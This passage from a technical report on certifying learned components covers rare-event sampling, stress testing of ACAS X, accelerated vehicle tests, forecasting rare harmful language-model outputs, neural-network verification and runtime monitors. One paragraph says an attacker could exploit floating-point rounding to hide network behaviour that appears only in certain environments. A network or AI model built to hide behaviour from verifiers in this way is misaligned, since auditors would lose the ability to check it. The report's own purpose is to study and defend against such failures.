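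Adding only a few such nights hardly helps. If one case in 10,000 comes from such a night, each failure there has a weight of 1,000. About 999 test campaigns in 1,000 would contain no such failure and would report half the true rate. The remaining one would report about one failure in ten demands. The estimate is "unbiased", meaning that its average over all campaigns is correct, but an auditor runs only one campaign. *Enhanced Importance Sampling* (2025) warns that when a component can fail in several ways, the method can miss the less likely ones in this way.

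In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) limit this problem by drawing a share α of the cases from the dangerous region and the rest from the operational profile. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for an even split. In the example, about 500 of the 10,000 cases would fall on maintenance nights, and the chance of at least one failure among them would be 39%.

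They also derive an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with confidence 1 − β:

*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/β)/(3(*N* − 1)),

where *Z* is the weighted estimate, *V* the variance of the weighted results and *W* the largest possible weight. They tried it on a simulated car that must brake behind another. They first worked out which distances and speeds were safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then tested that set with brakes that managed only 3. As the number of tests grew tenfold, the gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank about tenfold, compared with about threefold for random sampling.

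This advantage depends on finding failures. If a test with an even split finds none, the formula gives a bound of about 17/*N* at 95% confidence, nearly six times the 3/*N* bound from an ordinary failure-free record. DNV, the certification company that employs one of the researchers, adds in a companion article, *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, that the bound holds only if the simulator reflects the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are right.

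### Near-collisions in ACAS X

To repair a component, a developer mainly needs examples of how it fails. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

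The simulator used random numbers to draw the pilots' manoeuvres from a statistical model of American air traffic. A reinforcement-learning algorithm chose those numbers. It received a reward for bringing the aircraft closer together, and a larger one if the manoeuvres were probable under the traffic model. It required no information about ACAS X's internal workings. In 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, it found a near-collision, meaning the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random sampling with the same computing time found none.

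With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb and so gained no vertical separation. This can happen because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The 18% does not measure how often near-collisions occur. In a separate set of about six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 0.017%, a thousandth as often. The search also could not rule out near-collisions in the other 82 encounters, as a mathematical proof could. Researchers have attempted such proofs for ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

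Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which only one of ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, failed. With the same effort, they found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X allowed and 39 that only TCAS allowed. After a network is retrained, an auditor could similarly search for demands that the old version handled but the new one does not.

### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. The simulated cars around the vehicle mostly behave like drivers in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. A neural network learns when to make these moves and how often. Most moments in traffic involve no danger and add nothing to the network's training, so the researchers removed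 them. They weighted each crash by the probability of the whole sequence of manoeuvres in natural traffic, divided by the probability of that sequence in the test.

In the basic test, the vehicle drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and once in 310 in dangerous traffic. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the estimates. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic and 91,000 in dangerous traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. The speed-up was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the weights varied from crash to crash. By these figures, the accelerated test needed nearly 300 crashes to reach the precision that 30 would give in natural traffic.

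The largest claimed speed-up, about 100,000 times, comes from two test tracks where a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual traffic. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million tests in natural traffic. Nobody could run 20 million track tests to check that both methods give the same crash rate, so the evidence for the weighting comes from simulation.

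That evidence shows that accelerated simulation agrees with ordinary simulation. Feng and colleagues rely on the driving data behind their simulator to connect either one with real driving. They modelled mainly road geometry and moving vehicles, two of the six layers in a standard description of road scenarios, and left weather for later work. The test was also sensitive to how the network was trained, and it underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from traffic it was generating itself.

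### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model can give different answers to the same query. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular bad answer, even if it has not yet done so. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to the highest one expected in a much larger set of queries.

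Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the logarithm of the worst probability by the same fraction. The table shows an invented example in which that fraction is two-thirds.

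| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's models of the time, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts for the worst such query, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. About a third underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries underestimated it 72% of the time.

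With only ten points, the forecast can change depending on which queries are in the test, and a small test may miss the extreme cases. The researchers extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, although a popular model may receive billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, which would not match a situation where an attacker changes tactics.

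The method could be useful for a language model that drafts switching instructions in a control room or answers a bank's customers. The auditor would need a sample of realistic messages and an automatic check for the bad output, such as an instruction to energise a line under repair or a reply that reveals another customer's balance. A bank could test 1,000 messages and forecast the worst result among the next million. In a control room, however, the most important messages arrive in an emergency and may look nothing like the routine ones in the sample. The method cannot be applied to a conventional grid-screening network, because for any given state of the grid the network either always fails or never does.

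*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the probability of a rare bad output without designing a distribution *q*. The method generates many answers from the original model and repeatedly shifts computation to unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards that output. It identifies them from the model's internal calculations, so an auditor with black-box access could not use it.

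### Hazards the simulator leaves out

The main objection to simulated testing is that a simulator contains only the hazards somebody thought to model. For any other hazard, *q* is zero whatever the auditor does. The defence plans that failed to stop the Iberian blackout could have passed tests in a grid simulator that modelled lost generation but not runaway voltage.

Hazards that are in the simulator may also be unrealistic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. A simulator creates false confidence if it is easier to drive in than the real road, and false alarms if it has unrealistic flaws. Different simulators can also give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Nearly all the studies report some form of measurement or validation, but only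 61 combine measures from more than one area, such as sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Combining measures still does not establish which differences would change a test's conclusion.

Simulated hazards can be built from real events. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that retrieves records of real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) makes simulated drivers commit human errors, with probabilities fitted to the observed frequency of each type of crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulator and 3.00 in Michigan's records, and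 concludes that the simulator is faithful. Some of this agreement probably comes from fitting the error probabilities to crash data. The comparison also covers only human drivers' crashes, so it cannot show whether the simulator reproduces the conditions that make a learned component fail, such as glare on a camera.

Replaying a recording means testers don't have to invent the hazard, but the recording doesn't change in response to the component. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind it still moves as recorded. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the inputs that cause failures in tests on fixed inputs can differ from those that cause failures when the vehicle's actions affect what happens next.

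Replay suits a grid-screening network that only labels states, because its output does not alter the recorded state. Once operators act on a label, the grid's later states depend on it. The ACAS X simulator had a mild form of this problem. The real system warns pilots of nearby traffic before it tells them to manoeuvre, which makes sudden blunders less likely, but the simulated pilots did not react to these warnings, so the test was too harsh. For the 400,000 building controllers described earlier, replay could easily be too lenient, because a recording of grid frequency from before their installation cannot show what happens when they all respond to it at once. Replaying last year's prices is a fair test only for a trading model whose trades are too small to matter, because a large model moves the prices it responds to and its competitors adapt.

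Testers can also measure the gap between simulation and reality. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes methods that run the same trial in both and use the differences to correct the simulated result. Suppose 300 pairs of trials, drawn from the operational profile, all agree. By the 3/*n* rule, the real and simulated outcomes could still differ in 1% of cases. Even if the simulator shows only one failure in a million, the auditor cannot claim a real failure rate much below 1%. The auditor can assume a size for the gap instead of measuring it, but assuming a larger gap to be cautious weakens the claim. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives an error margin for the simulator that holds with a stated probability across every state in the model, but it does not cover states the model leaves out.

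A car maker can stage hundreds of events on a test track and pair each one with its simulation. A grid operator cannot cause a regional blackout to get such a pair, but can get one from any natural disturbance that instruments recorded well enough to simulate afterwards. Nobody can rerun a market crash with the same traders in the same frame of mind.

Finally, the operator can log every real event that the simulator could not have produced. If 10 of a grid's 2,000 recorded disturbances were of kinds seen only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about one in 200. The estimate does not show whether the component would handle a new kind of disturbance, and it becomes outdated as new solar farms and batteries change the grid. It is even less reliable for a bank or a market, where fraudsters and rival traders look for situations that the component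 handles badly, so a year without surprises may only mean that they have not found one yet.

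## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Tests, whether simulated or real, only cover the inputs that somebody ran. But a neural network is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear steps, so a program can reason about a whole region of inputs at once. Such programs are called verifiers. An auditor gives the verifier a network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and the verifier tries to prove that

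*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* in *X*.

The verifier proves that every input in *X* gives an output in *Y*, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. For a network that sets generator outputs, *X* might be every pattern of loads between 60% and 100% of their maximum, and *Y* every output within the generators' limits.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

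*a* = ReLU(*x*), *b* = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*.

Suppose the auditor wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are quick to calculate and always valid, but here they are too loose to prove the requirement. The method ignores the relationship between *a* and *b*, although *a* reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and *b* only when *x* is −1. In a network with many layers, this looseness builds up from one layer to the next.

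Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If *x* is at least 0, then *a* = *x* and *b* = 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, then *a* = 0 and *b* = −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. The exact maximum is therefore 1, and the requirement holds. Within each case the network is a linear function, which is easy to maximise. But each combination of neurons being on or off is a separate case, and *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

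Mixed-integer linear programming leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. Each neuron gets an extra variable *r* that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron, the solver receives four inequalities:

*a* ≥ 0, *a* ≥ *x*, *a* ≤ *r*, *a* ≤ *x* + 1 − *r*.

They force *a* to be 0 if *r* is 0 and to equal *x* if *r* is 1. The solver then searches for the largest *y*, skipping any group of cases that cannot contain a larger value than the best found so far. It returns the worst case and the input that causes it, which is more useful to an auditor than a yes or no. If the solver stops early, it still gives a valid upper limit on *y*, though that limit may be above the true maximum.

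Better bounds reduce the amount of splitting. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above the line (1 − *x*)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels and the limit on *y* is exactly 1, without any splitting. In larger networks, straight-line bounds usually leave a gap, and the verifier has to split some neurons to close it.

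### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system whose simulated near-collisions appeared in the previous section. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original design looked up each advisory in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and its five inputs give the distance between the two aircraft and their directions and speeds. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

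In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of an early prototype of these networks. They proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a neuron's output temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs these violations one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only after five repairs. It often needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons.

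| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If it is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked | 8 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network checked | 5 hours |
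| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network checked | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network checked | 11 hours |

The verifier's counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, mainly confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

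Another property failed in 35 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never receive the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. That judgement may well be right, but an audit report should disclose any requirement dropped after the component failed it.

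Each of these properties concerns a single advisory, so none of them covers collisions, which depend on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft move in between. To rule out collisions, the analyst has to combine the networks with the equations of motion. One way is to start from a set of positions, work out every advisory the networks could give there and every position the aircraft could then reach, and repeat from those new positions.

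*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) applies this kind of analysis to two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, and verifies that both are safe. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found the ACAS Xu prototype unsafe by working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. These assumptions all favour the system, so more realistic ones would not make it safe. But their analysis rounds the aircraft's position and speed before passing them to the network, so it strictly concerns an approximation of the prototype.

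Proofs about single advisories can still support a larger argument. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 177 regions of the ACAS Xu input space in which a verifier had ruled out some or all wrong advisories. Someone analyzing the whole system can then rely on those guarantees without examining the network again.

### Worst cases on the power grid

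Grid operators solve the optimal power flow problem to find the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without exceeding any limit. Neural networks can approximate the solution much faster. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) used mixed-integer programming to find the worst error such networks can make. It covered the DC version, a linear approximation of the grid's physics, on test grids of 9 to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect). Each network had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

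The table compares the largest violations among 100,000 sampled load patterns with the largest the solver found over all patterns. The figures are in megawatts, averaged over five trained networks.

| Test grid | Generator limit: worst sample | Generator limit: worst case | Line limit: worst sample | Line limit: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
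| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the networks' average error on test data was 0.31% of the generators' range, but some load pattern could push a generator past its limit by about 24% of the whole grid's maximum load. On the 57-bus grid, no load pattern in the set could overload a line. Finding the worst violations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

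Random samples missed these cases because the worst patterns lie at the edge of the permitted range. If a violation requires 20 particular loads to be in the most extreme tenth of their range, and the loads vary independently, one random sample in 10²⁰ meets that condition. Real loads do not vary independently, so some of these patterns may never occur, while others are quite plausible because a heatwave can push most loads up together. The proof does not show how likely these patterns are.

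The edge effect also suggests that developers can reduce violations by training a network on a wider range of loads than it will meet in service. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed each load's range from 60–100% to 68–92%, the worst violations on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size.

Venzke and colleagues call their results provable guarantees, but a shortcut in their calculation weakens this claim. If a neuron was always on, or always off, across the sampled data, they fixed it in that state. They fixed more than half of the neurons this way. An unsampled load pattern might switch one of them, and the calculated worst case could then be wrong. The guarantee is complete only if a separate bound shows that the fixed neurons can never switch.

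Networks that classify grid states as safe or unsafe need a different kind of proof. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, take a state that the network labels safe and search all states within a distance ε of it. If the network scores "safe" higher than "unsafe" for all of them, the label cannot change within that distance. They applied the method to grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses.

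This proof shows that the network gives every state in the region the same label, but not that the label is correct. If the true limit of safe operation runs through the region, the network mislabels every state beyond it. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore assume that the operator already knows the region to be safe. To rule out missed overloads, an auditor would instead choose a region in which every state is known to be insecure and prove that the network never outputs "secure" there. If the solver finds an input in a region where the label changes, the auditor can run the full physical calculation on that input to see whether the network is wrong or the grid's condition really changes.

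Later work uses verification to improve the networks as well as to check them. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, 2021) reduced the worst violations by including the grid's equations in training. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, 2025) trained networks to reduce the calculated worst case directly, using straight-line bounds like those in the two-neuron example. They used the full AC equations on grids of 57 to 793 buses, and claim to be the first to verify all operating constraints for networks on this scale. "Verification" here means finding a guaranteed limit on each violation, which can be above zero.

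Giraud and colleagues also compared two designs. One predicts generator settings and passes them to a conventional solver, which calculates the state of the rest of the grid. Standard verifiers cannot calculate bounds through that solver, because it repeats its steps until the answer settles. The other design is easier to verify because it predicts the voltage at every bus, so a verifier can check the flow on a line from the voltages at its two ends. However, the predicted voltages may not match demand exactly. Giraud and colleagues accept a mismatch of up to 1% across the system. On a grid supplying 30,000 megawatts, other controls would have to make up as much as 300 megawatts.

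### The size of network a verifier can handle

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

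The ACAS Xu problems are still part of the competition, now with a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property. The 69 power-grid problems have an average time limit of ten minutes and use optimal power flow networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs. The tools must show that violations of power balance, line, generator and voltage limits stay within a tolerance when loads vary around a known workable pattern.

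*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) gives a procedure for rewriting questions about a grid in the standard format for general-purpose verifiers. These questions often include the equations of the physical network, which such verifiers did not accept.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. Its size makes verifiers look more capable than they are, because each problem covers only small changes to one image, sometimes to a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are much harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. One set of problems uses two transformers that have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and classify tiny images with about 60% accuracy. The verifier must prove that their answer stays the same when every pixel changes by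 at most one brightness level out of 255. Some image-generating networks in the competition also contain transformers and are larger, but they have only five inputs.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. The competition includes six image classifiers trained this way. With 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN still ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 images. The two networks trained to withstand changes of up to eight brightness levels classified only about 57% of images correctly, and the verifier could certify only about 35%.

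A language model with 400 billion parameters is over five million times larger than either of the two transformers that classify tiny images. Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the set *Y* of acceptable replies to a customer's question. One set of competition problems does concern language, including whether a chatbot recognises when somebody asks if it is human. In these problems, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. The proof covers only the small network, so it does not apply if the language model converts an unusual wording of the question into numbers outside the verified region.

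Verifiers are therefore practical for many neural networks of the size used in power grids, with a few hundred inputs. For the camera networks in a driverless car, they can prove that small changes to particular images have no effect, a much weaker result than proving that the car will detect every pedestrian.

### From a proved property to no serious fault

Even a correct proof covers only the property the auditor wrote down, and that property may leave out the hazard. The DC approximation holds the voltage constant at every bus, so a proof based on it could not have ruled out the runaway voltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal. An auditor can add properties, and the AC proofs do include voltage limits. But optimal power flow describes a steady state, so these proofs still don't cover the seconds when generators disconnect one after another.

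The set *X* may also leave out conditions that the real grid will face. Venzke and colleagues assumed a fixed arrangement of lines, so their proof no longer applies if the grid loses a single line. On a small system, the auditor can repeat the calculation for each possible outage. At five minutes each, the 177 single-line outages of the 118-bus system would take about 15 hours on the same laptop. Loads above the stated maximum or new solar farms would also take the grid outside *X*.

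A grid operator can check whether each demand lies inside *X*, the set of inputs the proof covers, by comparing each load with its limits. The operator can then combine the proof with an operating record. If the component cannot fail in a particular way inside *X*, its probability of failing in that way is at most the probability that a demand lies outside *X*. After 30,000 independent demands, all inside *X*, the operator can be 95% confident that the probability of a demand lying outside *X* is below one in 10,000. The operator doesn't need to know the right answer to any of those demands. The method works poorly for images, because the verified regions are tiny neighbourhoods around particular pictures, and almost every new picture lies outside them.

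*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* checks a fresh random sample of outages in each time window instead of relying on a fixed set. Its guarantee holds even if the fast screening method is inaccurate, because that only increases the number of full calculations. But the auditor has to accept a small probability of a missed violation, which a proof would rule out within the set it covers.

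Sensors are a further weakness, because a proof applies only to the numbers the network receives. If a meter reads 10% low, the network may give an answer that is right for the reading but wrong for the actual grid. The proof can allow for sensor error when the auditor knows its likely size. For example, if meters are accurate to within 1%, the verifier can check that the label stays the same for every reading within 1% of the true state. Such a proof does not cover a failed meter or a forged signal.

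Camera errors are much harder to describe as a set. One competition problem covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, far smaller than the vibration in any moving vehicle. Another joins an aircraft-taxiing controller to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, so the verifier can cover every image the generator produces for a range of positions. As with any simulator, auditors still have to ask whether real cameras produce images that the generator does not.

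The deployed component may also use different arithmetic from the proof. Most verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) adds that the order of operations can vary with the hardware and software that run the network. An attacker could use this to hide behaviour that appears only in a particular environment. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem, because the deployed network would still use the less precise kind.

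The usual remedy is to leave a margin. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.0001, the auditor can prove a requirement that is stricter by that amount. For checking whether a power line exceeds its rating by 10%, the margin for accidental rounding is likely to be small. But someone has to establish the limit on rounding error for every environment where the component will run, and an attacker may design the network to make rounding errors large.

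The verifier itself may have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes claiming a counterexample without supplying it. The winner had one such answer, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955. The tally probably misses some false proofs, because the right answer to most problems is unknown, and a false proof is then detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, an auditor should run at least two independently written verifiers on any property that matters.

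### What testing cannot provide

The 118-bus result shows what a proof can add. If all 100,000 load patterns had been independent tests, the auditor could have claimed with 95% confidence that at most three patterns in 100,000 push a generator more than about 149 megawatts past its limit. Most were training examples, so the evidence is weaker. The solver found a pattern that causes a violation of about 998 megawatts. It also proved that no pattern in the set causes a larger one, provided that the neurons Venzke and colleagues fixed never switch. A directed search might have found the same pattern, but no finite number of tests could have ruled out a worse one.

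That limit doesn't depend on the operational profile. It holds even if unusual load patterns become common or an attacker chooses the loads, as long as the loads stay in *X*. Retraining invalidates the proof, as it does an operating record, but the auditor can repeat the calculation in minutes.

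## Designs that limit what a faulty component can do

When nobody can verify a component, such as the neural network that processes a driverless car's camera images, engineers can still design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does no serious harm. The auditor then claims that the component's faults cannot cause a hazard, rather than that it has no serious faults. Most of the evidence for this claim concerns parts that are much simpler than the component.

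In the easiest case, every possible output is safe. Suppose a neural network controls a battery, and the hardware limits the battery's power to a level that the local lines can always carry. Then no output from the network can overload a line. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe behind such a limit, so somebody still has to show that the network is worth using.

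When some of a component's outputs would be dangerous, the system needs a runtime monitor, a separate part that checks the component and can block its outputs. It also needs a fallback that takes over after the monitor blocks an output.

### One demand through a monitored system

Adelard distinguishes monitors that check a component's inputs, its internal state and its outputs. They could all be used with the optimal power flow networks described earlier, which propose an output for every generator. One demand would then go through these steps:

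1. An environment monitor compares the current loads and line layout with the conditions for which the operator has tested the network. If they fall outside those conditions, the system goes straight to the fallback.
2. The network makes its proposal. A health monitor looks for signs of trouble, for instance by changing the loads slightly and checking that the proposal hardly moves.
3. A behaviour monitor runs a conventional power-flow calculation on the proposal and compares every line, voltage and generator with its limit.
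4. If the proposal passes, the control system carries it out. If it fails, the system uses a conventional solver instead, or keeps the previous schedule while an operator decides.

The third step provides most of the protection, because the power-flow calculation does not depend on how the network reached its answer. The health monitor provides weaker evidence, because it relies on the network's own behaviour. The environment monitor is simple to build when the inputs are loads but can be very hard to build when they are images. Software may be unable to judge whether a picture has adequate lighting, so Adelard suggests installing lamps and measuring the light level. It also advises against relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

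If the monitor rejects any proposal that loads a line above 90% of its rating, the operator gains a margin for error but cannot use the last 10% of the line's capacity. The neural network can be quite unreliable and still useful when a conventional calculation can check each proposal. If one proposal in ten fails the check, the operator runs the slow solver for only a tenth of demands.

Grid operators can fall back on a conventional solver, but Adelard expects most AI components to have no conventional replacement, so the usual fallback is a safe state or a human. A safe state such as keeping the previous schedule is safe only until the loads change, so the fallback has its own operating domain.

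### A complex channel beside a simple one

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) ask how much a simple channel can add to the case for a complex one when either can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and will eventually fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail in a critical way however long it ran. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where the reactor can be shut down by either a software-based protection system or a hard-wired one with few functions.

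Let *p*A be channel A's probability of failure on demand and *p*B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect channel B never does. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect channel B, namely that it fails every time channel A does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B.

If channel A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

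The multiplication requires "A fails on this demand" and "B is imperfect" to be independent, which they are for known values of *p*A and *p*B. Channel B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, easy and hard alike, so a failure of channel A on one demand gives no information about whether B is perfect.

The 10⁻⁵ figure averages a 99% chance that the system never fails with a 1% chance that it may fail as often as once in 1,000 demands. The chance of any failure in 100,000 demands is therefore at most 1%, compared with 63% for a system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands. But if both channels ever fail on the same demand, the auditor knows that channel B is imperfect and should expect more failures at channel A's rate.

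Nobody knows either number exactly. The value for channel A can come from an operating record or from tests drawn from the operational profile. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 demands without a failure support a claim that the channel fails at most once in 1,000 demands, at 95% confidence. Directly supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. The value for channel B is a judgement based on its design, proofs and tests. Littlewood and Rushby find values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but concede that nobody has experience of assessing them. If channel B fails a single test in the final assessment, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the developers must replace the channel.

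An auditor's doubts about the two channels may also be connected. If channel A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a safety requirement, channel B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a probability *C* that a common cause defeats both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

With *C* at 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends not claiming a common-cause probability below 10⁻⁵. Another method, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", uses confidence levels instead of *C*. An auditor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻³ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻² can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵.

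The doubts are easier to separate when each channel has a different kind of evidence. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the method to programs that must meet deadlines. Channel A runs all the software, and its evidence comes from measured running times. Channel B runs only the critical parts, and its evidence comes from calculating the longest time they could take. The evidence would divide in a similar way for a learned component beside a small, verified monitor.

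### Why two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose instead that both channels are complex and each fails on one demand in 1,000. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, which is usually far too optimistic because some demands are hard for both channels. If each channel fails on 10% of the hardest 1% of demands and never on the others, it still fails on one in 1,000 overall. But even if the two fail independently within the hard demands, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of all demands, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their rates.

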